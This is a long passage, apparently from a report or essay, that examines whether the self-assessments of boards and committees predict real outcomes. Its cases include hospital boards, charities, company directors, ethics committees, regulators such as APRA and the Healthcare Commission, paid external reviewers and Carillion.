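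Tsai, Jha and Gawande (2015), in *Hospital board and management practices are strongly related to hospital performance*, reduced one weakness of these surveys by adding a separate measure of management. They combined surveys of hospital boards in the United States and England with scores for how hospitals handled operations, monitoring, targets and staff. Their co-author, the economist Nicholas Bloom, uses interviewers who score managers against a fixed grid. According to excerpts published by Relias Media, management scores were significantly higher at hospitals whose boards paid more attention to quality and made better use of clinical data. High-quality hospitals also had better management.

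The scores describe the managers, though, and the study's information about boards still comes from surveys. The result makes it more plausible that boards influence care through the people who run the wards. It could equally mean that good managers bring better quality data to the board, which then spends more time discussing it.

English results on board practices are much less encouraging. *Effective board governance of safe care* (Mannion, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found no statistically significant relationship between the attributes and processes that boards reported and any patient safety outcome. The link between board engagement and quality was also generally weaker in Jha's English survey than in the American one.

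The most likely reason is that almost all English boards had learned to give the same answers. In a survey of 150 trusts, all 145 that replied said their board had a subcommittee that discussed patient safety. About 98 per cent had set measurable safety goals, and 90 per cent included safety in the chief executive's performance review. The survey took place in 2011 and 2012, after the scandal over poor care at Stafford hospital, and Mannion and colleagues suggest that boards may have learned the importance of signalling that they took safety seriously.

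A factual question can therefore lose its value once everyone knows the right answer. If a regulator recommends quality committees, weak boards will set them up too, and having one will no longer indicate anything about care. American boards answered Jha and Epstein's survey in late 2007 and early 2008, when many still openly said they did not follow such practices. *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that only 44 per cent of boards put quality among their top two criteria for judging the chief executive.

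People also answer questions about practice from memory, and those on the same boards remember differently. In Joshi and Hines's study, chief executives said 35 per cent of board meetings were devoted to quality, while chairs said 27 per cent. An evaluator could settle the difference by timing the agenda items in a year's minutes.

Other records, such as those of executives' pay, may show whether a practice that boards report affects their decisions. The Incidental Economist cites research by Karen Joynt and colleagues in which American hospital chief executives' pay was unrelated to clinical quality, although it was higher at hospitals with more satisfied patients and more advanced technology. Boards that say they judge executives on quality don't seem to have paid them accordingly, though they may act on quality in other ways, such as by dismissing a chief executive.

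The English tables contain one hint that a board's actions may be more informative than its answers. Trusts where a larger share of the board replied to the questionnaire had fewer never events and more reported safety incidents. The model predicts about 0.8 fewer never events at a trust where three fifths of the board replied than at one where one fifth did, against an average of 1.7. Both results would fit a board that takes safety seriously and staff who report problems. But the researchers included the share only as an adjustment, and the same trusts tended to have more *E. coli* infections, so this is an idea to test on new data.

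Factual questions are most useful when the answer is an amount, because boards that all tick "yes" may still differ in how much they do. Almost every English board would now give the same answer if asked whether safety counts in the chief executive's review. Their answers might differ if they were asked how much last year's safety results changed the chief executive's pay, and those answers could be checked against the payroll.

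## What the comparison shows in charities, companies and safety committees

Hospitals all treat patients, so researchers can compare their death and infection rates. Two charities, such as an orchestra and a food bank, may both publish accounts but have little else that can be compared. Studies of charity boards have therefore mostly used the organisation's finances or people's opinions of it as the outcome.

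### Charity boards and their finances

The best-known positive result comes from Jackson and Holland's study of 34 nonprofits. Gill and colleagues report that boards' scores on all six BSAQ dimensions correlated significantly with the organisations' financial performance. If each organisation counts as one case, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant in a sample this small, so the significant correlations tend to be overestimates.

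A bigger problem is that directors know their charity's finances when they rate its board. In *Nonprofit Organizational Effectiveness*, Herman and Renz (2002) studied local American charities in 1993–94, and 44 of them again in 1999–2000. They found that financial results influenced how both board members and chief executives rated the board's effectiveness. In the second round, the number of recommended practices a board followed was unrelated to how board members, funders or chief executives rated its effectiveness.

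Jackson and Holland's correlation could therefore be a halo effect. To check, a researcher would have to compare the ratings with later finances and adjust for the finances directors already knew about when they gave the ratings.

In *Exploring the Association Between Board and Organizational Performance in Nonprofit Organizations*, Brown (2005) measured charities' performance using both finances and respondents' opinions. Boards of charities with stronger finances made a greater strategic contribution. Charities that respondents rated more highly had higher-scoring boards on every dimension. Shared-source bias would produce this difference, but the opinions may also have covered parts of a charity's work not shown in its accounts.

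*Using Self-Assessments to Improve Board Performance and Build Nonprofit Capacity* (Carman and Millesen, 2023) also compares boards' ratings with financial records. It covers ratings from 2,512 board members and 156 chief executives at 156 American nonprofits, with each organisation's revenue taken from its tax filing. Higher revenue went with a significantly higher rating in 17 of 18 regressions, one for each group's rating of each of nine board roles. But revenue measures size more than success. Larger nonprofits may attract better directors, or their directors may be more impressed by the organisation.

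### What other people think of the same charities

Gill and colleagues used outsiders' opinions as the outcome and found a much stronger correlation. Across 27 Canadian organisations, boards' overall checklist scores correlated at 0.77 with an outsider's rating of the organisation. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.89, so even the low end is higher than any correlation in the hospital studies.

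The correlation is suspiciously high for a comparison with a single person's opinion. If one outsider's rating had a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect measure of the organisation would correlate with it at only √0.6, or 0.77. Either the outsiders were more reliable than that, the result was partly luck, or boards and outsiders made some of the same errors. Shared errors are quite likely, since each organisation nominated its own outsiders and both groups would have known its reputation. Two outsiders rated each of 18 organisations, which could have shown how closely outsiders agree, but the analysis used only one rating from each pair.

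The study also illustrates shared-source bias. Executive directors reported how many board members left each year, and Gill and colleagues compared this turnover with two sets of ratings.

| Who rated the board | Correlation with the outsider's rating | Correlation with turnover, as the executive reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Board members | 0.77 | −0.35 |
| Executive director | 0.56 | −0.69 |

Turnover correlated about twice as strongly with the executives' ratings as with the boards' ratings. Executives who were unhappy with the board may have remembered more departures, or held the departures against it. This is more likely than executives being better judges of boards, because in that case their ratings should also have agreed better with the outsiders'. With fewer than 30 organisations, chance may account for part of the gap.

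Green and Griesinger (1996) found the opposite pattern in 16 organisations for adults with developmental disabilities. Chief executives' ratings of the board were more closely related to the organisation's effectiveness than board members' own ratings were. The study measured effectiveness using external evaluators' ratings and accreditation surveys, which are the closest thing in this research to a safety inspection. Accreditors may also look at how an organisation is governed, so the board ratings and the survey results may partly cover the same practices. With 16 organisations, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study is too small to show whose ratings are better.

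In a much larger survey, Bradshaw, Murray and Wolpin (1992) asked the chief executives of about 400 Canadian nonprofits about their boards. According to Gill and colleagues' summary, 13 features of how boards worked, including strategic planning and well-run meetings, correlated with at least one of four measures of effectiveness. Two were opinions, one of the organisation's success in its mission and one of its reputation. The other two were growth in its budget and the size of its deficits. A feature could be among the 13 because it correlated with an opinion alone, so separate results for the two financial measures are needed to tell whether good boards have sounder finances.

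The result can depend on whose opinion a researcher uses. In both rounds of the Herman and Renz study, board members, funders and senior staff rated the same boards and organisations differently, sometimes significantly so, and the researchers therefore refused to average the ratings. Funders seemed to be influenced more by the prestige of a board's members than by what the board did. A board could therefore raise its rating among funders by recruiting a well-known banker who rarely attends meetings.

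Herman and Renz conclude that a nonprofit's effectiveness is whatever its important stakeholders think it is, and that there is no objective effectiveness to measure. If they are right, no self-rating of general effectiveness can have criterion validity, because there is no single criterion. Their argument is persuasive for a word as broad as "effective" but much weaker for narrower claims, because whether a charity became insolvent or a client was injured in its care doesn't depend on who is asked. An evaluator can accept their point about effectiveness and still test a board's claim about safety against injuries.

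They propose asking each group how well the organisation does on whatever matters to that group. The answers were strongly related to every group's ratings of effectiveness. But the same people gave both the answers and the ratings, and a satisfied funder will naturally be favourable in both.

### When the rating is also the outcome

Some research on self-assessments has no separate measure of how well a board performs. Carman and Millesen asked whether boards that follow recommended practices perform better, but they measured performance by ratings from board members and chief executives. The chief executives also reported which practices their boards followed. Boards that formally evaluated their chief executive received significantly higher ratings in 17 of the 18 regressions, but boards that do formal evaluations may also tend to view themselves more favorably.

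The questionnaire counts "poor" as one point, "fair" as two and "don't know" as three, so a director who knows nothing about the board's financial oversight gives it a higher score than one who thinks it is fair. The two groups' labels also seem to be swapped in the published table of averages, since the scores labelled as individual chief executives' include fractions, which are impossible for a sum of whole numbers. Findings that hold for both groups are therefore more reliable than differences between them.

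Training studies can have the same weakness. Holland and Jackson (1998) compared boards that undertook development activities with boards that did not, and the first group's scores on the Board Self-Assessment Questionnaire improved significantly. Those boards may have become better, but they may also have learned which answers score well, or rated themselves higher because they wanted to believe the effort had been worthwhile.

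Directors don't always rate their boards highly, though. In *Building Capacity in Nonprofit Boards* (Millesen and Carman, 2019), 800 board members of 42 performing-arts organisations rated their boards on 66 items. On about three quarters of the boards, at least 75 per cent of members said the board was good or excellent at projecting a positive public image. But on a third of the boards, at least 75 per cent rated it poor at tracking progress towards the organisation's goals. Such differences between items make the ratings more useful for deciding what to work on.

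On 62 per cent of the boards, at least three quarters of members rated the monitoring of the organisation's financial health as good or excellent. The researchers collected the organisations' tax filings to describe the sample. Later filings could provide a better test of these ratings by showing whether the organisations with highly rated monitoring had fewer unexpected deficits than the rest.

Nicholson and colleagues argue that groups struggle to assess what they produce but can validly describe their own internal features, such as whether members have clear objectives. If so, directors' answers about whether members feel able to disagree deserve more trust than their answers about whether the board keeps people safe. Researchers would still need to test separately whether boards with freer discussion have better outcomes.

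### Company directors

In a survey described by Posner (2017), three quarters of directors rated their boards very or extremely effective. Directors are more critical when asked about particular behaviour. In a survey reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they said that boards reach consensus too quickly and that directors don't express their honest opinions in front of management. Both habits would be serious faults in a committee meant to question managers about safety.

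*Corporate Board Attributes, Team Effectiveness and Financial Performance* (Payne, Benson and Finegold, 2008) is one of the few studies to compare company directors' ratings with outside records. Directors at 210 companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, rated their board's effectiveness and features such as its expertise, its power to challenge the chief executive and the time it had for its work. The researchers took data on financial performance from archives. Companies whose boards rated themselves as more effective had significantly better financial performance.

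With 210 companies, a correlation of only 0.14 is statistically significant. If the correlation were that small, the higher-rated of two boards would belong to the better-performing company about 54 times in 100. Significance alone therefore doesn't show that a shareholder would find the ratings very useful. Payne and colleagues conclude that effective boards contribute to good performance, but a halo effect, in which good performance leads people to rate the board more highly, would produce the same correlation.

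Shareholder returns in the years after the rating would be a harder test. If a company is already known to be doing well, its share price should largely reflect that, so ratings based only on that success would not predict later returns. Ratings might predict returns if directors knew something about the quality of oversight that investors didn't, but only if it affected the share price, and much of a board's safety work may not.

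Other surveys rely on directors for the outcome as well as the assessment of the board. In McKinsey's *A time for boards to act*, more than 1,100 directors described both their board and their company's financial performance relative to its peers. Directors who described better board dynamics and processes also reported stronger performance. Researchers could check performance against public accounts for many companies, but they would need to know which company each director serves, and many directors will answer frankly only if their company isn't identified.

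*Directors' Perceptions of Board Effectiveness and Internal Operations*, published in *Management Science*, draws on a survey of 577 directors of American public companies in 2015–2016 and interviews with 75 directors. It found a strong relation between how effective directors thought their board was and how the board operated internally. Because directors reported both, the result shows what they associate with a good board, but not whether boards that operate this way oversee companies better.

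The study defends its use of perceptions by pointing out that boards have many duties, while a public outcome such as a restatement or a change of chief executive captures only one. This is a fair criticism of research that judges a whole board by its restatements, but no particular event could prove a broad perception wrong. Researchers can cover more of a board's work by choosing several independent outcomes in advance, such as restatements for the audit committee and serious injuries for the safety committee.

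No published study seems to match the ratings from companies' annual self-evaluations with later restatements or enforcement actions. Lawyers are part of the reason. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Evaluations Fall Short* (2017), the company's general counsel or an outside law firm often carries out the evaluation. Payne and colleagues add that directors fear that even rating the board could harm their relations with investors and one another, and that disclosure could help shareholders sue if trouble came later. Companies with excellent ratings might want to publish them, but if only those companies did, the sample would be badly skewed.

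Even with the data, the test would need many companies. Suppose 5 per cent of companies restate their accounts each year, and companies whose boards rate themselves in the lower half do so twice as often as the others. Among 210 companies, a researcher would expect about seven restatements in the lower half and three or four in the upper half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researcher would need about 1,300 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within one year. A stock exchange could collect that many self-ratings in confidence and publish only the overall correlation, which would remove some of the legal risk.

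### Committees of workers and managers

Many workplaces have a joint health and safety committee, where workers and managers discuss hazards and propose remedies. These committees are closer to the work than a committee of directors is, and government agencies keep records that researchers can test them against.

In *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees* (1984), Boden, Hall and colleagues studied 127 manufacturing firms in Massachusetts. Having a committee made virtually no difference to complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, or to its citations for serious violations. The researchers then looked closely at 13 committees. Plants where people perceived the committee as more effective had fewer complaints and fewer serious citations.

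This is one of the few positive results in which insiders supplied the rating and a regulator recorded the outcome. It's encouraging, but with only 13 committees, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant. The people who rated a committee may also have known about the complaints and citations at their plant. The two outcomes aren't independent either, because a complaint can bring an inspector, who may then find a violation. Workers might complain less because the committee fixes problems, or because they are afraid to complain.

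A larger American study tested a more formal claim. Pennsylvania gives firms a 5 per cent discount on their workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, if they have a certified safety committee. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) compared the injury rates of participating firms with those of similar firms outside the programme. Participants' rates did not fall faster. But among participants, injuries fell more at firms that complied well with the programme's rules, according to audits, than at firms that complied poorly. Many firms did not comply, for example by not training their committee members.

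An insurer would learn more from the audits, which checked whether a firm met the rules, than from the certificate, which recorded only the firm's claim that it did. Training may not have caused the lower injury rates, since a firm careful enough to train its committee is probably careful with its machinery too, but it still helps predict them.

In a later review, Yassi and colleagues (2013) reached a similar view of what makes joint committees work. They emphasised training, access to information, a clear mandate and commitment from senior managers, all of which an outsider could partly check. Like the hospital research, these studies suggest that a committee's existence is a poor guide to how well it works.

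The Massachusetts result may not apply to directors. A machine operator on a joint committee sees a missing safety guard every day, while a director usually learns of it only if a manager reports it.

### Research ethics committees

Research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, review studies on people before they begin and can demand changes or refuse permission. Like a directors' safety committee, they mostly read documents written by the people who want to go ahead. They have existed for decades and make many decisions a year, so there should be plenty of evidence about how well they work.

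There is surprisingly little evidence on how well research review committees protect the people taking part in studies. Abbott and Grady (2011) found 43 empirical studies of American committees, which documented many differences and inefficiencies in how the committees reviewed research but did not settle this question.

Silverman, Sleem and colleagues (2015) asked the chairs of committees in Egypt, South Africa and India to complete a self-assessment scored out of 200. The average score was 137. Committees with their own budget scored higher, but how often they met made no significant difference. The chairs answered anonymously, which probably made them more frank but also meant that nobody could later match a committee's score with what happened in the studies it approved.

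The deeper difficulty is choosing which outcome to measure. Injuries to participants, an obvious choice, are rare in most research, and some trials of treatments for serious illness are dangerous even when a committee has reviewed them well. Regulators can check whether committees follow the rules, but a committee can follow them and still misunderstand the risks. Researchers care about speed, but judging committees by it would favour those that approve everything. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) argued that evaluations had neglected outcomes and should examine what review does for participants, including how well they understand a study they have agreed to join. Interviews can test this understanding, but ensuring it is only part of a committee's job.

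One useful test is to compare different committees' decisions on the same study, which requires no agreement on the right outcome. Green and colleagues (2006) followed a health services study that needed approval at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Local conditions may justify some differences, but the sites can't all have judged the same risk correctly. The test can't show which committees were right, and all 43 could have been wrong even if they had agreed.

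### Success that leaves no trace

When an ethics committee stops a dangerous trial, nobody can identify the patients it saved. The same is true when a safety committee of directors, at a chemical company or an AI developer, delays a start-up that would have ended in an accident. Needless caution is just as hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a good trial that never took place.

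Counting the proposals a committee sends back is only a partial check on its work. Suppose one committee sends back six of 40 proposals in a year and another sends back none. The second may approve anything, or managers may have learned not to bring it weak proposals. An evaluator could try to find out which by asking for earlier drafts and checking whether managers made the proposals safer before the committee saw them.

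An evaluator can also test a committee by sending it a proposal that it should reject. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent three private ethics committees a proposal for a fictitious study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. The investigators knew that the proposal was unsafe, so they could judge the decisions without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

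A single fake proposal would reveal little about a committee, but a series could reveal more than years of accident records. Suppose a good committee catches 80 per cent of seriously flawed proposals and a weak one catches 50 per cent. The good committee is then about seven times as likely as the weak one to catch exactly eight out of ten planted proposals. In the earlier example, three years without a serious accident were only about 2.5 times as likely at the safer plant. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, and the members must not know which proposals are fake. Even then, the test measures only whether the committee notices dangers that appear in its papers, and managers may leave the worst ones out.

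## Whether outside reviewers and regulators judge boards better

Outside reviewers have less reason than directors to flatter a board but usually see less of it, so their verdicts, like self-ratings, need to be tested against independent outcomes. Regulators are well placed to run such tests because they can require a board to assess itself and then inspect the organisation. An Australian regulator has collected self-assessments from dozens of large institutions, and an English regulator has both collected them and inspected some of the organisations that wrote them.

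### Australian banks, insurers and pension funds

In May 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, published an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank. The inquiry found that continued financial success had made the bank less attentive to non-financial risks, such as breaking rules and treating customers badly. It also found that people at the bank were complacent, and so collegial that they criticised one another too little.

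APRA then asked the boards of 36 other institutions to assess their own governance, accountability and culture in writing. The institutions were nine banks and other deposit-takers, nine general insurers, four life insurers, three health insurers and eleven pension funds. APRA let them choose their own methods. Some interviewed directors and surveyed staff, and many hired consultants to challenge the findings. A small number treated the exercise as box-ticking and argued that Commonwealth Bank's problems could not arise in a business like theirs.

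APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) found that almost all the institutions admitted weaknesses but were "notably less critical" of their boards and senior managers. Many said their board was respected and challenged managers suitably, but also admitted problems in most or all of the areas the inquiry had covered. APRA's deputy chair, John Lonsdale, also noted how positive boards were about themselves even where they had found serious weaknesses.

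This contradiction is evidence against the boards' self-ratings even without an outcome to compare them with. Part of a board's job is to see that the institution manages its risks, so weak risk management under a good board needs explaining. A new board might have inherited the problems, or a good board might have made the institution more candid about them. But the institutions reported that directors and senior managers already knew about most of the problems, some of which had lasted for years.

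APRA compared the self-assessments with one another and challenged some of their findings, but it did not report how many statements were false. Some institutions admitted reporting breaches of the rules after the legal deadline. A regulator could therefore test the self-assessments further by counting late reports at all 36 institutions and checking whether those with the most favourable accounts of their boards had fewer.

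In July 2019 APRA raised the minimum capital requirements of three of the largest banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank and Westpac, by A$500 million each. It had raised Commonwealth Bank's by A$1 billion the year before. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The requirement is not a fine, but it raises a bank's funding costs. If shareholders' money costs a bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, an extra A$500 million of capital adds about A$25 million a year to its costs. Westpac (2019) said the requirement would remain until APRA was satisfied that the bank had completed its action plan.

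An evaluator can't use these increases to test the self-assessments. APRA (2019) based them on weaknesses the banks had identified in their self-assessments, so the two would agree even if the banks had described themselves inaccurately. The increases may also make future self-assessments less honest, because the three banks were penalized for problems they had reported themselves. A regulator could counter this by imposing larger increases for weaknesses it discovers than for those a board admits, but it would have to look for weaknesses itself.

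### English hospital declarations

From 2005–06 the board of every National Health Service (NHS) trust in England had to declare publicly whether the trust met each of the government's core standards, such as one on reporting incidents. The Healthcare Commission, which inspected the NHS until 2009, then checked the declarations against other data and inspected some of the trusts.

Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, explain how the Commission chose them. In 2007–08 it had more than 1,700 items of data from 35 organisations. It converted each item to a common scale:

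z = (trust's result − standard) / standard error

The standard error here is the typical chance variation at a trust that exactly meets the standard. The Commission then combined the scores relevant to each standard. Higher scores were worse, so several weak signs of a problem could add up to a strong one. For example, four unrelated indicators with z-scores of 1 combine to a score of 2, which would be unusual at a trust that met the standard. If the four correlate at 0.5, the combined score is only about 1.3 because they partly repeat one another.

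The Commission flagged a board's declaration that it met a standard if the data, after allowing for their quality, suggested otherwise. It ranked trusts by their number of flags and inspected the top 10 per cent. It also inspected a random sample of the remaining trusts, at first 10 per cent and later 7.5 per cent. Inspectors used their own criteria to decide whether a trust met the standard.

In 2006, inspectors overturned 26 per cent of the declarations of compliance in the high-risk group and 13 per cent in the random group (Bardsley, *Using routine intelligence to target inspection of healthcare providers in England*, 2009). Bardsley worked for the Commission, so he was assessing his employer's method, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

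### Random and targeted checks

The table applies these rates to 1,000 declarations of compliance. It assumes that every trust makes the same number of declarations and that inspectors check a typical selection of them.

| Trusts | Declarations | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent by risk | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| All others | 900 | 117 | 13% |
| Total | 1,000 | 143 | 14.3% |

The Commission found that 26 per cent of the declarations it checked at high-risk trusts were wrong, compared with 13 per cent at randomly selected trusts. If it had inspected only high-risk trusts, it might have concluded that a quarter of all declarations were wrong, nearly twice the true figure. It also couldn't have known whether its risk scores worked, because 26 per cent might have been normal everywhere. The 13 per cent is slightly too low for trusts as a whole, because the Commission drew the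 random sample only from trusts it had not already chosen as high-risk. Weighting the two groups by their size gives 14.3 per cent.

Targeting finds more errors for the same effort. A hundred checks at high-risk trusts would find about 26 wrong declarations, while splitting them equally between the two groups would find about 20. Splitting the checks lets inspectors estimate the overall rate, but they would find about six fewer errors. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because once inspectors have visited the riskiest trusts, the next ones down the list are likely to have fewer errors.

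Targeting also misses most of the false declarations. In the table, 117 of the 143, or 82 per cent, come from trusts that the risk scores did not flag. A clean risk score makes a false declaration less likely but does not rule one out. The Commission used problems found in random inspections to choose better data for the next round. For some standards it had little or no relevant data, so random inspections were the main way to find false declarations.

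The rates are less precise than the number of declarations suggests, because a careless board may get several of them wrong. Suppose inspectors check ten declarations at each of 40 random trusts and find 13 per cent wrong. If all 400 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 10 to 16 per cent. To allow for the grouping, the evaluator divides the number of declarations by

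1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number checked at each trust and ρ is the correlation between declarations from the same trust. If ρ is 0.1, the 400 declarations are worth only about 210 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 8 to 18 per cent. Checking five declarations at each of 80 trusts would be more informative, though it would take more travelling.

The error rate of 14 per cent covers only standards that boards said they had met. To judge candour, an evaluator also needs to know how many standards boards admitted missing. If they admitted missing 5 per cent of all standards, for example, trusts would be missing just over 18 per cent in total. Boards would then be admitting only about a quarter of the failures, even though 86 per cent of their declarations that they had met a standard were right.

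In June 2008 the Healthcare Commission (2008) announced that all 391 trusts had made their declarations, and that more of them were claiming to meet more of the standards than the year before. Either care had improved or boards had become bolder in their claims. Repeating the random inspections each year can help show which. If boards claim to meet more standards and inspectors overturn no more of those claims than before, care has probably improved.

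An inspector's decision is also an opinion, though it is better informed than one formed by reading the declaration. If inspectors knew which trusts the Commission considered risky, they may have searched harder there, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. A trust can also meet a standard for reporting incidents and still harm its patients.

Risk scores depend on statistical choices too. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* reports that hundreds of patients died needlessly at the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford hospital, between 2005 and 2009. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after emergency admission at 168 trusts for one quarter of 2006. Whether Mid Staffordshire clearly stood out depended on how they allowed for ordinary differences between trusts. Too small an allowance makes dozens of ordinary trusts look alarming, but raising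 it too far hides a dangerous one.

### Inspectors' ratings of leadership

The Care Quality Commission replaced the Healthcare Commission in 2009. Since 2013 its inspectors have judged hospital services on five questions, including whether they are "well led". According to *Wisdom of patients*, the Commission gives each service one of four ratings, from "inadequate" to "outstanding", and uses unpublished rules to combine these into ratings for hospitals and trusts.

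No published study seems to have tested whether the "well led" ratings predict what happens to patients afterwards. Comparing them with the "safe" ratings from the same visit would risk shared-source bias, because the same team gives both.

Comparing one inspection with the next is also misleading. By March 2017 most trusts had received only one rating, and those with a second had typically done badly the first time. Because of regression to the mean, their ratings would tend to improve on the next visit even if their leaders changed nothing.

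A better study would compare each trust's "well led" rating with its infections and deaths over the following two years, adjusting for its earlier record. The Commission had published ratings for 204 trusts by then, just enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 before any adjustment. A null result would therefore not rule out a modest relation.

Inspectors' ratings can cluster much as directors' do. Picker (2021), a charity that runs patient surveys, reports that the Commission rated 974 of 1,350 general practices, or 72 per cent, as "good". When Picker's researchers used patients' survey answers to predict the ratings, they did no better than if they had guessed "good" every time. The answers did help to identify practices with a higher risk of a poor rating, which is useful because the Commission has about 1,400 inspectors for 49,528 locations and has to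 decide where to inspect.

A small difference can change an official rating. Under an older star-rating system, Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge dropped from three stars to two in 2004–05. Spiegelhalter and colleagues attribute the drop to the hospital falling short of an agreement on working hours by four junior doctors out of 417. Someone who read only the stars would have thought the hospital had become noticeably worse.

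Ratings also depend on whether inspectors understand the criteria in the same way. The King's Fund (2025), a health policy charity, heard that some of the Commission's staff were unclear about how its current assessment framework was supposed to work. A regulator can measure the problem by sending two teams separately to the same trust and comparing their ratings. If the teams often disagree about how well a trust is led, the ratings cannot predict other outcomes well.

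### Commercial governance ratings

Investors can buy ratings of companies' governance from outside firms. These ratings are easier to test than confidential reviews because the rating firms cover thousands of companies and record their scores before the results are known.

*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested whether commercial ratings of American companies predicted later restatements, shareholder lawsuits, operating performance and share returns. The study concluded that the ratings did not predict these outcomes well enough to support the claims that most of the rating firms made for them. It also found little or no relation between the ratings of one large firm, RiskMetrics, and its advice to shareholders on how to vote.

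This is stronger evidence than the null results from hospitals, because a test on so many companies is much less likely to miss a useful relation. Governance may still matter, since boards may differ in ways that affect companies but that the ratings don't capture.

One likely reason is that raters rely on what companies publish about themselves, a criticism that Booth and Nordberg cite. An outsider can count independent directors and read committee charters, but can't see whether anyone asks a difficult question. The ratings therefore largely measure structure, which earlier research has linked only weakly to performance. Companies can also learn which features earn points and adopt them without changing how the board works.

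Commercial ratings can also reflect chance rather than quality. HealthGrades, an American company that rates hospitals, gave one star to hospitals with significantly worse results than expected and five stars to those with significantly better ones. Its test would put 5 per cent of exactly average hospitals in each group by chance. HealthGrades reported that about 10 to 15 per cent of hospitals fell in each group. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore estimate that between a third and a half of the hospitals given one or five stars did not deserve that rating.

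### Reviewers whom the board pays

A consultant hired by the board can interview directors and watch them at work. British companies use such reviewers more than most, partly because their governance code recommends them. In a Spencer Stuart survey cited by Nordberg and Booth, 43 per cent of British firms had used an external reviewer, compared with 12 per cent in Norway, Sweden and Finland and none in Poland.

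Eight of the 17 directors whom Booth and Nordberg interviewed had been through a total of 20 external reviews. They generally thought these more valuable than self-assessments. A reviewer who has seen many boards can compare them, and interviews bring out tensions that don't show up on a form. Boards were also more likely to act on the advice because they had paid for it. One director said that merely deciding whether the board could stand up to an outsider's scrutiny prompted it to improve.

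The directors also described ways a review can go wrong. Some would not discuss certain problems with a third party. Others worried that a reviewer who attended a single meeting would misread it. One reviewer went to a board dinner and reported that the directors seemed too friendly. A director thought this was a misunderstanding, since people can argue in a meeting and still be civil over dinner.

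The reviewer's presence can also change the meeting. One director noticed colleagues speaking up because "they were being marked". Another recalled a chair who reminded the directors what he expected of them just before the reviewer came in, so the reviewer saw a partly rehearsed performance.

One director put the cost of a review at £10,000 to £15,000. If a consultant charges £1,500 a day, that pays for about seven to ten days. That is enough time to interview nine directors, read some papers, attend a meeting and write a report, but it leaves little time to find out what managers have kept from the board.

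The reviewer also depends on the client for future work. In Britain the chair is supposed to commission the review, which covers the chair's own performance. A consultant who reports that the chair silences criticism may not get the next contract. Companies have to disclose any other connection with the reviewer, but the reviewer may still want to be hired again. This is a reason to suspect that reviewers soften their verdicts, but it isn't proof. Researchers could test this by comparing reviewers who may be rehired with reviewers on a single, final contract.

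These interviews show what directors think of external reviews, but not whether the reviews are accurate. Nordberg and Booth describe empirical research on board evaluation as still in its infancy, and no published study seems to compare paid reviewers' verdicts with later restatements, accidents or penalties. Most verdicts are confidential, so outsiders can't make the comparison. Booth and Nordberg mention one argument that investment analysts may judge boards better than consultants do. Whatever access analysts have to boards, they publish forecasts that anyone can check later.

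### Carillion

External reviewers found the board of Carillion, an outsourcing company, "highly effective". The company's final annual report also claimed complete compliance with the UK governance code, according to Booth and Nordberg. Carillion went into liquidation in early 2018, and two House of Commons committees investigated. Their joint report, *Carillion* (2018), was scathing about the directors. The committees found that the non-executives, whose job was to scrutinise the managers, could offer no convincing evidence that they had had any effect.

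The inquiry had a large advantage over the reviewers, however, because the outcome was already known. A halo effect can also work in reverse, making a decision that seemed reasonable at the time look reckless after a collapse. Someone comparing the two verdicts should give most weight to facts the reviewers could have found during their review, such as what the directors had been told about the company's debts.

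A single failure, or a list of them, can't show how often favourable reviews are wrong. Suppose 350 companies have external reviews and five later collapse, four of them after favourable reviews. The table gives two possibilities for the other 345.

| How reviewers behave | Collapses among companies with favourable reviews | Collapses among companies with unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| They criticise 50 boards | 4 of 300 (1.3%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
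| They criticise 6 boards | 4 of 344 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Reviewers' criticism is a serious warning if they criticise only six boards, but barely a warning if they criticise 50. Yet newspapers would report the same five collapses and the same four embarrassing reviews in both cases, because the cases differ only in how many of the surviving companies' boards were criticised, and nobody investigates those companies. If most boards get good reviews, an evaluator who collects only scandals will also find that most of the failed boards had good reviews.

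The evidence from Commonwealth Bank has the same limitation. APRA investigated the bank because things had gone wrong there, so the inquiry could not show how common the problems were. Asking 36 other institutions was a sensible next step, although APRA chose them and most were large.

### When an outside review adds information

An outside review is most useful when the reviewer can see evidence that the directors did not supply. A reviewer who interviews only directors and reads only board papers will share the board's mistakes. At a chemical plant, for example, a reviewer could find the overdue valve tests in the maintenance log and check whether each one was reported to the safety committee. This requires access to staff and records, and the right to investigate a problem without asking the chair first.

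The reviewer should also have nothing to lose by reporting what they find. A regulator or stock exchange could choose the reviewer and pay them from a fund that all companies contribute to. A cheaper improvement is to appoint each reviewer for only one review and have the first draft sent to someone other than the chair.

Random selection makes a review harder to prepare for. If the board records its meetings, the reviewer can choose three from the past year at random, so the chair can't coach anyone beforehand. The reviewer can also choose incidents at random, since a company that picks the examples will pick the ones it handled well. A regulator can reserve some inspections for boards chosen at random, as the Healthcare Commission did, and publish how often those boards' statements prove wrong.

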